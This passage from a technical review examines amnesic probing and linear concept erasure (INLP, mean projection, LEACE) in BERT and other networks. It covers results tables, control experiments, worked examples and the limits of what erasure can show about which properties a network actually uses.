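| Fine part of speech (45) | 13.22 | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 31.76 | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
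| Named entity (19) | 86.09 | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Start of a phrase (2) | 59.25 | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase (2) | 58.51 | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

The original accuracy was 94.12% for the first three properties and 94.00% for the others, which came from a different collection of text.

Coarse part of speech, which distinguishes nouns, verbs and ten other classes, gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by less than 5. Restoring the labels brought the accuracy back. Named entities show the same pattern with smaller effects.

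Elazar and colleagues also concluded that dependency labels are important for word prediction, but the evidence is much weaker. Erasing the labels removed so many directions that BERT could hardly predict anything afterwards, and removing random directions had almost the same effect. Restoring the labels did not return accuracy to its original level, so the erasure must have removed other useful information too. A later reproduction, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025), confirmed the result for coarse part of speech, but found that removing random directions did more damage than INLP for both dependency labels and fine part of speech.

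The phrase boundaries are the best evidence that a successful probe can find something the output does not need. A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but BERT did very slightly better after the erasure. Accuracy alone might hide a change in BERT's less likely guesses, so Elazar and colleagues also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities of the word v before and after the erasure, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It was 0.01 for both phrase boundaries, the same as with random directions. For coarse part of speech it was 3.21, against 0.36 with random directions.

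Elazar and colleagues also ranked the six properties by probe accuracy and by importance for word prediction, and found almost no relationship between the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was about 0.085, with a p-value of 0.871. But six properties are far too few to rule out even a strong correlation in either direction, since a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.78 to 0.84.

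The correlation also depends on how one measures a probe's success. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy of the six, at 93.5%, but always answering "not a name" gets 86.1%. Ranking the probes by how far they beat the most common label, and the properties by how much erasing them lowered the model's accuracy, gives a correlation of 0.77. This doesn't show that probes measure importance, because properties with many labels both leave a probe more room to beat the most common label and cause INLP to remove more directions. The phrase-boundary result is more convincing than either correlation, since one counterexample is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee a large effect.

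### When BERT has to guess the word

BERT was originally trained to predict hidden words from the rest of the sentence. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment in this setting, masking each word before BERT predicted it. Before any information was removed from its representations, BERT's accuracy was about 57%.

Most of the results were similar. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 54.6%. Erasing phrase ends now lowered accuracy by 1.5 points instead of raising it slightly, and erasing random directions lowered it by 0.4. For dependency labels, INLP removed 820 directions from a space with only 768 dimensions, so many of them must have overlapped. Accuracy was 4.67% after either the erasure or the random removal, presumably because neither left anything useful in the activations.

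The restoration control is harder to interpret when the words are hidden. With the coarse part-of-speech labels restored, BERT predicted 66.5% of the hidden words, above its original 57.0%. The restored labels give BERT information it previously had to infer from the context. They can therefore raise accuracy even if the erasure also destroyed something else, so a full recovery is weaker evidence of what INLP removed than it was when the words were visible.

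The effect of erasing coarse part of speech varied greatly with the type of word:

| Hidden word | Original accuracy | After removing random directions | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| Particle | 96.4 | 95.7 | 18.7 |
| Determiner | 82.3 | 83.5 | 16.6 |
| Pronoun | 70.3 | 61.9 | 33.2 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 44.9 | 35.0 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 38.9 | 34.3 |

English has few conjunctions and determiners but thousands of nouns, so knowing a word's class narrows down the options far more for "and" or "the" than for "table". After the erasure, BERT often predicted nouns and verbs where conjunctions and determiners belonged. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues examined, "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, noun and verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982.

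They also erased one distinction at a time, such as whether a word is a determiner, using 60 rounds of INLP each time. Erasing the determiner distinction lowered overall accuracy from 57.0% to 51.0%. Erasing whether a word is a noun lowered it to 55.8%, and erasing random directions lowered it to between 56.1% and 56.5%. The average effect of erasing part of speech thus comes mostly from a few classes of words.

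### Erasing at earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues then erased properties at earlier layers and let the remaining layers run on the edited activations. New probes showed that the later layers often recovered the erased information. When the words were visible, erasing coarse part of speech at any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. Erasing it at higher layers lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

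When the words were hidden, later layers recovered much less of the information erased early on. After erasure at the second layer, probes on later layers were only 33% to 42% accurate, while always guessing the most common label would give 32%. A likely reason is that a visible word's activation still identifies the word, so later layers can recover its usual part of speech. For a hidden word, they have only the context, and the erasure has also removed the neighbouring words' parts of speech.

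Because of this recovery, erasing a property early in the network may have little effect on the output even if later layers use it, and the layer with the best probe score need not be the layer where erasure does the most harm. For hidden words, erasing coarse part of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although linear probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. Erasing phrase ends did the most harm at layer 6. The small effect of erasing phrase boundaries at the last layer therefore shows only that the output layer hardly depends on them, and BERT may use them earlier.

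With the words visible, layer 11 mattered most for both coarse part of speech and named entities. Erasing them there lowered word-prediction accuracy by about 41 and 31 percentage points more than erasing random directions did. This partly contradicts Tenney and colleagues, who had concluded from probes that BERT handles parts of speech in its early layers and named entities later. However, they studied a larger version of BERT, so the two results may not conflict. At some layers, erasure improved word prediction, which is hard to explain as the loss of useful information.

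### What a change in output can establish

Elazar and colleagues advise caution in drawing causal conclusions from their results. INLP removes whatever linear classifiers can use to predict a label, which may include features that only correlate with the property in the data. A network may also have no separate representation of a concept like part of speech, and if so, no edit could remove it cleanly. The researchers describe what they erased as an approximation of the property.

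"Amnesic Probing" also does not rank the properties by importance, because INLP removed 738 directions for one and 22 for another. The random-direction control accounts for the number of directions removed for each property, but it does not make the effects comparable across properties. For similar reasons, the paper warns against comparing effect sizes for visible and hidden words.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found direct evidence that a probe can combine features a model uses with others that matter much less. They studied a linear probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a language model instructed to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then listed the features most closely aligned with the probe and those to which the model's answer was most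 sensitive. Removing features on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features on only the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% for features on both lists against 9% for those on only the probe's list.

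Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output does not prove that the network doesn't use the property, because the network may store the same information elsewhere or reach the answer by another route. Ravichander and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, that the network does not need the property for the task if it performs just as well without it. This is reasonable as long as the erasure is complete. But a network can use information that it does not need, just as a driver who normally follows road signs may still get home when the signs are missing.

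### A task that requires the property

An unchanged output is more informative when the task is one that a network cannot do without the property. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on subject-verb agreement. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT should give "goes" a higher probability than "go", because the subject is "boy", not the nearer word "keys". BERT does this well, so it must use the subject's number somewhere. If erasing number at the right place had no effect, the erasure would probably have missed the encoding BERT uses.

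Lasri and colleagues ran INLP separately on nouns and verbs, then erased grammatical number at either the subject or the hidden verb. BERT got worse at agreement when they erased the directions learned from nouns at the subject, or those learned from hidden verbs at the hidden verb. When they swapped the two sets of directions, the erasure had almost no effect on agreement. This is a useful addition to the random-direction control because the swapped directions also encode number, but for a different kind of word. The damage therefore came from removing the particular encoding that BERT used at each position.

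Erasing number information at the subject reduced agreement accuracy only up to layer 8, while erasing it at the hidden verb reduced accuracy only after layer 9, so by then BERT had moved the information from the subject to the verb. To find out how, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention across ranges of layers. Preventing the hidden verb from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by only about 10%, but preventing every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40%. Much of the number information evidently reaches the verb through other words.

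## How cleanly can a property be erased from a representation?

Amnesic probing is reliable only if it erases all of a property and nothing else. Elazar and colleagues call these aims completeness and selectivity, but "preservation" is a clearer word for the second because Hewitt and Liang already use "selectivity" for their own measure. Incomplete erasure can hide a network's use of a property, while damage to other information can make the network seem to use a property it ignores.

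INLP does badly at preserving other information. If the 738 directions it removed for dependency labels were all independent, only 30 of BERT's 768 dimensions would remain for everything else that BERT encodes about a word. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment, INLP had to remove 779 directions. The activations spanned 739 dimensions before the edit and 110 after it, so many of the removed directions must have overlapped.

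### One projection instead of many

INLP's classifiers are usually support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two groups. The direction they find depends on the points nearest the gap and ignores the rest. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out that the bulk of the two groups can therefore stay far apart after a projection. Their alternative, mean projection, removes the direction that joins the group means μ₁ and μ₂:

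w = μ₁ − μ₂

x′ = x − (x·w / ‖w‖²) w.

Suppose plural nouns have a mean of (4, 2) and singular nouns a mean of (−1, −3), the two points used earlier to illustrate INLP. Removing the component along the classifier's direction, (3, 4), left them at different places. Removing the component along the difference between the means, (5, 5), moves both to (1, −1). For a property with k labels, making all the means equal requires removing at most k − 1 such directions.

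Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared mean projection with INLP on word embeddings, using 7,500 words associated with men and 7,500 associated with women. One mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to do the same. Mean projection also disturbed the other words less. When they checked the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 random words, mean projection had changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, while INLP had changed 43.

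The later rounds of INLP apparently behaved much like random projections. After 35 rounds, the embeddings' correlation with human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489. But one mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave 0.478 on average, so the improvement had little to do with gender.

Mean projection has a weakness of its own, since a few extreme points can pull a mean away from the bulk of its group.

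### Linear guardedness and LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a label is linearly erased exactly when the mean activation is the same for every class. They say that activations X linearly guard a label Z if no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, under any convex loss, such as squared error or log loss.

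Linear guardedness holds if and only if every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every label. To see why, let Zⱼ be 1 for examples with label j and 0 for the others. Then

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ]).

The covariances are therefore all zero exactly when every label has the same mean activation. In that case, if the loss is convex, no linear predictor does better than the best constant prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a label is its prediction at that label's mean activation, which is the same for every label. Because the loss is convex, varying the predictions around that average cannot lower the expected loss. Conversely, if some coordinate covaries with a label, a linear regression on that coordinate predicts the label better than any constant does.

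This condition also determines how many directions an eraser needs to remove. Let Σ_XZ be the matrix of covariances between activations and labels. An edit that replaces x with Ax + b changes the covariances to AΣ_XZ, so it works exactly when AΣ_XZ = 0. The matrix has one column per label, but the columns add up to zero because every example has exactly one label. Removing 40 directions is therefore enough for the 41 dependency labels.

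Many edits satisfy the condition. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

LEACE(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean activation, then multiplies by W, which rescales and decorrelates the coordinates so that each direction has a variance of 1. P projects onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, which keeps only the part that covaries with the labels. W⁺ reverses the rescaling and decorrelation, and LEACE subtracts the result from x.

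A made-up example shows what the rescaling achieves. Let g be 1 for plural and −1 for singular, let t be 1 for past tense and −1 for present, and suppose the two are independent. An activation stores them as (g + t, t). The group means for number are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so mean projection sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves (0, t). LEACE uses the correlation between the coordinates to subtract only g, leaving (t, t). Both edits erase number, but a later layer that reads tense from the first coordinate would still work only after LEACE.

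LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a linear probe fitted to those same data after LEACE must perform at chance, so its failure is no evidence about new examples.

### What language models lose without parts of speech

Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic experiment on BERT with the words visible, erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and a linear classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always choosing the most common one. The effect of LEACE on word prediction was mild until layer 8 and largest at layer 11, the layer that Elazar and colleagues had singled out. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6.

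Because LEACE changes representations so little, it can be applied to every layer of a network, a procedure Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser to the first layer's input, run the edited activations through that layer, fit the next eraser to the output, and repeat this for each later layer. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited network would work less well, because each edit changes the input to later layers.

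They scrubbed parts of speech from two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. For comparison, they used random erasures of the same size and an older method, SAL, which also guarantees linear guardedness but ignores correlations between coordinates. The figures are bits per byte of text, so lower is better:

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
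| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech, and that using SAL alone would have exaggerated this reliance. The conclusion about SAL is convincing because two erasers with the same guarantee gave very different results.

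LEACE may exaggerate the effect too. Predicting tokens from their frequency alone takes 2.66 bits per byte on Pythia's data, and three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse. A model that had lost only parts of speech should still be able to use the topic and the preceding words. Dozens of successive edits probably produced activations that the later layers could not handle.

### The BERT results with better erasers

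Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then ran the full amnesic procedure on BERT with all three erasers. They tested three of the six original properties, since the data for the other three were unavailable. These are the percentages of visible words that BERT reproduced correctly, with the result for an equal number of random directions in brackets. Without any edit, BERT scored 94.12%:

| Eraser | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
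|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 2021 | 7.05 (12.31) | 12.31 (56.47) | 61.92 (89.65) |
| INLP, repeated | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

The repeated INLP runs failed the random-direction control for dependency labels and fine part of speech, so they don't show whether BERT uses either property. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and removing them did more damage than removing random directions every time.

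Most of the accuracy loss reported in 2021 therefore came from INLP itself. Erasing dependency labels lowered BERT's accuracy by 87 percentage points with INLP, but by only 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. For coarse part of speech, the losses were 32, 7 and 4 points. The results still support the claim that BERT's output depends on these properties, and for dependency labels the support is stronger than it was in 2021. When BERT had to predict masked words, erasing dependency labels also lowered its accuracy, from 57.0% to 44.6% with mean projection and to 48.2% with LEACE, while erasing random directions left it above 56%.

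The effect of erasure also still differed by word type. Both new erasers lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points and had almost no effect on verbs. INLP had also lowered accuracy on particles by 44 points, but the new erasers had no effect there. The samples for some word types seem to have been very small, so the exact figures are weak evidence.

Restoring the labels also gave results that favor the newer methods. Accuracy was then almost 97% for every property after LEACE or mean projection, but only 87% for dependency labels after INLP, so INLP had removed something that the labels could not replace.

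However, the random-direction control is easier to pass with these methods, because removing 41 random directions hardly changes an activation. The cosine similarity between the original and edited activations was 0.97 after removing random directions, compared with 0.83 after removing the 41 directions chosen by mean projection. Part of the extra damage may come from the larger edit. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also report only one run of each experiment, although they say that repeated checks gave similar results.

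### When the probe finds the wrong direction

A probe can learn a direction that gives weight to other features, even when a direction without them would predict the property perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved this for max-margin classifiers in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. If a feature used for the network's task helps separate the examples nearest the boundary, the probe will give it some weight because that widens the margin.

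Take four activations in which the first coordinate encodes the property and the second encodes the answer to the task. Those with the property are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without it are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone separates the two groups, with the nearest points 1 unit from the boundary. Along the direction (1, 1), the nearest points are about 1.41 units away, so the probe prefers that. Projecting it out gives

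(1, 1) → (0, 0)

(3, −1) → (2, −2)

(−1, −1) → (0, 0)

(−3, 1) → (−2, 2).

A task classifier that reads only the second coordinate used to classify all four points correctly, but it can no longer classify two of them, although it never used the property. The property is still readable from the other two. Mean projection would avoid both problems here because the group means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so it would remove only the first coordinate.

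Kumar and colleagues also ran INLP on their classifiers that ignored a concept, using data in which the concept was correlated with the correct answer. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced this classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tried. On two collections of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers relied on the concept.

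Stopping INLP early can also make a classifier depend on the concept being erased. On artificial sentences where the concept matched the answer 80% of the time, this happened after a few rounds to a classifier that had ignored the concept, because the projections had mixed concept features with task features. The random-direction control would not reliably detect such errors, since random directions rarely coincide with the ones the task needs. As a more direct check, Kumar and colleagues suggest running the erasure on a network known not to use the property and confirming that nothing changes.

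Better erasers cannot fully solve the problem when the property and the task are correlated. He and colleagues proved that an eraser then faces a conflict. Suppose it makes the property unreadable among examples with the same task label, so that the mean activation is m₀ for every example with label 0 and m₁ for every example with label 1, with or without the property. If a fraction π₁ of the examples with the property have label 1, and a fraction π₀ of those without it, the overall means of the two property groups differ by

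(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Linear guardedness over the whole data set requires this difference to be zero. If the property and the task are correlated, π₁ and π₀ differ, so m₁ must equal m₀, and the activations then contain no linear information about the task. An eraser such as LEACE must therefore either remove that information or leave the property readable within each task label.

He and colleagues used LEACE on a model's activations for chest X-rays to erase whether a patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. Across all patients, an attacker with the erased activations was worse at detecting the tube than one who knew only the diagnosis, so the erasure looked complete. But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect the tube from the erased activations.

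### What a linear erasure leaves behind

Even after a perfect linear erasure, a nonlinear classifier may still be able to read the property. On the gendered words, an MLP still separated the two groups with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and 85.0% after INLP. A Transformer's feed-forward layers are also nonlinear, so they might be able to use the remaining information.

Nonlinear erasers exist, but they have to remove other information too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a concept became steadily harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a method on synthetic data built from known variables. The erased concept stayed unrecoverable throughout, but a variable that depended on it became harder to recover as the dependence grew. Belrose and colleagues doubt that a general method for nonlinear erasure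 is possible without knowing how the data were generated, because activations could in principle hold a property in encrypted form.

Linear layers can also recover an erased property if the network then chooses among several options, because that choice is nonlinear. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with four clusters, which could lie at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). If the first and third contain singular nouns and the other two plural nouns, both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so no linear probe can predict number better than a constant guess. But a classifier with four labels can identify the cluster, and therefore the number, by taking the dot product of the activation with each of the four points and choosing the largest.

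Researchers tested whether a classifier's predictions can leak gender after it has been linearly erased from BERT's activations for short biographies. They trained classifiers whose labels were chosen to reveal as much about gender as possible. Between four and eight labels were enough to recover gender almost completely. With two labels, little leaked, consistent with their proof that, under certain assumptions, a two-way classifier cannot leak an erased property. An ordinary classifier may not leak gender, since these were designed to do so.

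The result still weakens a common argument for erasing at the last layer, which is that a linear output layer cannot recover what a linear probe cannot find. BERT's output is a choice among tens of thousands of words. Erasing phrase boundaries left BERT's predictions unchanged, which showed that they did not require the linearly readable part of that information.

### Measuring completeness and preservation

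In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) scored both aims from 0 to 1. They studied BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and were meant to leave that of the other noun ("keys") unchanged. Separate probes, trained on different sentences, read the number of each noun before and after each edit.

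For an erasure, completeness is 1 if the probe gives singular and plural equal probabilities afterwards, and 0 if it is certain of either. Preservation is 1 if the probe's prediction for the other noun does not change. The overall score, called reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Canby and colleagues also tested edits that switch the number instead of erasing it, for which completeness means that the probe becomes certain of the new value. These are the results at the last layer, with each method at its best setting:

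| Method | What it does | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear switch | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear switch | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Strengthening any of these edits eventually harmed the other noun's number, so no method fully achieved both aims. The nonlinear switches were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, which suggests that BERT encodes number less linearly in its earlier layers.

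The low completeness of the erasures is harder to interpret. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but pushes activations across their boundaries instead of removing the directions they use. Canby and colleagues suspect that the probes are unreliable on erased activations because no real sentence has a subject without a number. Their measure also penalises confident but uninformative predictions. If a probe predicted "plural" with certainty for every erased activation, completeness would be 0, even though its predictions would reveal nothing about the subject. The scores are better evidence that erasure produces unnatural activations than that INLP leaves two thirds of the information in place.

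### Keeping only the property

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested amnesic probing on a task where the right answer depends on exactly two known features. The network sees two sentences that differ in one noun phrase and decides whether the first implies the second. The features are the relation between the two noun phrases and whether the context preserves or reverses that relation. For example, "I own a dog" implies "I own an animal", but "I don't own a dog" does not imply "I don't own an animal".

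They used INLP on the last activation before the classifier in several networks. The two RoBERTa models that handled the task well both started at about 80% accuracy. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Erased | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| Effect of the context | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Both features together | +0.32 | −1.67 |
| The correct answer itself | −1.57 | −16.53 |

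The usual reasoning implies that the first model used neither feature, nor any information about the correct answer, even though it still got 78% of the answers right. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removed too few directions from activations that store the same information many times over. A linear classifier that gets 78% right would itself be a successful linear probe for the answer, so either the erasure failed or the classifier was nonlinear. RoBERTa's standard classifier does contain a nonlinear layer, which would explain the result.

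They proposed the opposite edit, called mnestic probing. If P is INLP's final projection, mnestic probing replaces an activation x with (I − P)x instead of Px, so that only the directions found by the probes remain. They added these directions a round at a time and watched how quickly accuracy recovered. Accuracy rose sharply with the directions for the correct answer and with those for both features together, and almost as sharply with those for the relation between the phrases. It rose little faster with the directions for the effect of the context than with random directions.

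Amnesic probing tests whether a network needs certain directions, while mnestic probing tests whether those directions are enough. Mnestic probing is more informative when a network stores the same information in several places, because removing one copy may have no effect. But it needs careful controls, since accuracy must eventually recover as more of the activation is restored. Restoring as few as three random directions sometimes recovered the model's full accuracy and sometimes left it far lower, so the result of a comparison with a single random draw could depend heavily on which directions were drawn.

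## Does erasure work as a test on the steps of an algorithm?

Amnesic probing began in linguistics, with properties such as a word's part of speech. The result of a step in an algorithm differs from these properties because it is an exact function of inputs that the network usually still represents. In addition problems, for example, erasing a carry can also damage the representation of the digits it was computed from, so the carry can appear essential even if the network doesn't use it. If the digits survive, a later layer can compute the carry again, and the test can then miss a carry that the network needs.

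### Erasing AND from two bits

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and a network stores them as the activation h = (x₁, x₂). Its task is to output x₁ + x₂, which it does by adding the coordinates and rounding to the nearest whole number. It never computes x₁ AND x₂, which is 1 only when both bits are 1.

A researcher who suspects that it does can run the whole amnesic procedure. A linear classifier decodes AND perfectly by checking whether the coordinates add up to more than 1.5. The mean activation is (1, 1) when AND is 1 and (1/3, 1/3) when it is 0, so the direction to erase is (1, 1). LEACE removes that direction around the overall mean of (1/2, 1/2):

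| Input | Correct output | AND | Erased activation | Output after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |

The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) are now identical, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

The result then passes both standard controls. Removing a random direction leaves every output correct half the time and does as much damage as the erasure the other half, so accuracy averages 75%. Restoring the AND label separates (0, 0) from (1, 1) again, and a new output layer with a few nonlinear units can return accuracy to 100%. A purely linear layer reaches only 75%, because the erased (0, 0) lies midway between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network computes AND.

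The output depends on the information in AND, since the sum is 2 exactly when AND is 1, but that information comes directly from the two bits. Erasing x₁ OR x₂ would remove the same direction, so the experiment can't distinguish a test of AND from a test of OR.

The same thing can happen with the earlier network that copies the three decimal digits of N and computes the remainder after division by 16 without computing the quotient. In the copied digits, the direction that best predicts the quotient ⌊N/16⌋ is nearly the same as the one that predicts N, with weights proportional to 100, 10 and 1. Erasing that direction removes nearly all of the first digit. The network needs this digit to compute the remainder, so its accuracy drops and it appears to use the quotient as a step.

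### XOR and the opposite error

Now suppose the network's task is to compute x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1. The mean activation is (1/2, 1/2) whether XOR is 0 or 1, so XOR has zero covariance with both coordinates. A linear regression of XOR on the activation has an R² of 0, and LEACE removes nothing. But the next feed-forward layer can compute XOR from the two bits with a single nonlinear neuron, and the output can depend on it completely. A null result at the earlier layer shows only that XOR was not yet linearly readable there.

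Once that layer has written XOR into the residual stream, the activation is (x₁, x₂, XOR). LEACE replaces the third coordinate with its average, 1/2, and leaves both bits untouched. If the output layer reads XOR from that coordinate, accuracy falls to 50%, and the test has worked. But if another feed-forward layer comes before the output layer, it can recalculate XOR from the bits, and the output may not change.

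### Erased properties that come back

An erased property can return in the next layer. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, studied AION-1, a Transformer trained on astronomical surveys. They used it to estimate a galaxy's redshift, a stand-in for its distance, from an image and brightness measurements. They applied LEACE to the first layer's output, averaged over all tokens, to erase how spread out the galaxy is. A linear probe's R² for this property fell from 0.903 to 0, but right after the second layer's attention it was back up to 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. The second layer could have recovered the property from the 576 tokens that described parts of the image.

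AION-1 does use the property. When the researchers replaced each image with a compact blob of equal brightness, the R² of the redshift estimates fell from 0.931 to 0.556, well below the 0.869 achievable without an image. The estimates worsened most for the most spread-out galaxies. The erasure also had an effect that lasted to the end of the network, where a probe for redshift lost 0.054 in R², compared with 0.011 when the eraser was fitted to shuffled labels. Either the recovered version of the property was an imperfect substitute, or LEACE had removed something else that helps to predict redshift.

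Deleting a component can mislead in the same way. Each attention layer in AION-1 has 12 heads that run in parallel. Decoding a galaxy's spread from the best head in the first layer gave an R² of 0.767, but zeroing that head changed the R² of the redshift estimates by less than 0.002 in every group of galaxies. The other eleven heads together encoded the spread just as well, with an R² of 0.771.

In language models, other components can also compensate for a deletion. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that deleting one attention layer caused another to make up for it, even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect for individual heads too, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

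Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this is not repair. Some later units already oppose a signal in the intact network, and deleting the signal also ends their opposition. The researchers tested four language models on judging statements true or false, a task in which one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect. They varied the strength λ of those neurons' signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict. The contributions were close to a straight line:

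contribution = own + γλ.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and negative for 52 of them. A unit with a negative slope opposes the signal at λ = 1 and stops at λ = 0, so deleting the signal seems to do less harm than its importance would suggest. Ahmad and colleagues varied neurons instead of erasing labels, but erasing a step could have the same problem if later units oppose that step.

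### Looking for the weights that compute a step

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, tried to avoid these problems by searching for the weights that compute a step. Their method, circuit probing, works as follows:

1. Freeze the network and choose one attention or feed-forward block.
2. Train a mask that keeps some of the block's neurons and switches off the rest. The training rewards masks for which inputs with the same value of the step produce similar outputs, and inputs with different values produce different ones. A penalty keeps the selection small.
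3. Store one output of the masked block for each value, and classify new inputs by whichever stored output is nearest.
4. Delete the selected neurons from the full network and measure its accuracy.

The third step is much stricter than an ordinary probe. Lepori and colleagues trained a small one-layer Transformer on a² + b modulo 113, with one token per number. The network has to square a but not b. A linear probe can still read b² from any copy of b, because b is a single token. The linear probe scored 100% on b² throughout almost all of training, whereas circuit probing scored 54.9%.

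Chance accuracy here is about 50%, because b and 113 − b have the same square modulo 113 but the stored output comes from only one of them. A block that merely passes b along gets only that number right. To score close to 100%, a block has to give both numbers similar outputs, as it would if it squared its input. For a², circuit probing exceeded 90% before the network could reliably solve new problems.

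Amnesic probing with LEACE led to the same error as in the AND example. Erasing b² lowered accuracy throughout training, although the effect was smaller by the end. Lepori and colleagues explain that b² is linearly readable from the identity of b, so erasing b² damages an input the network needs. Circuit probing and a test that swapped activations both indicated that the network did not use b².

Deleting neurons alone would have been no better, because deleting the circuit that the method found for b² also ruined the network's performance. Lepori and colleagues reasonably disregard this result because the circuit had failed the nearest-output test, but this means that test, not the deletion, protects against false positives.

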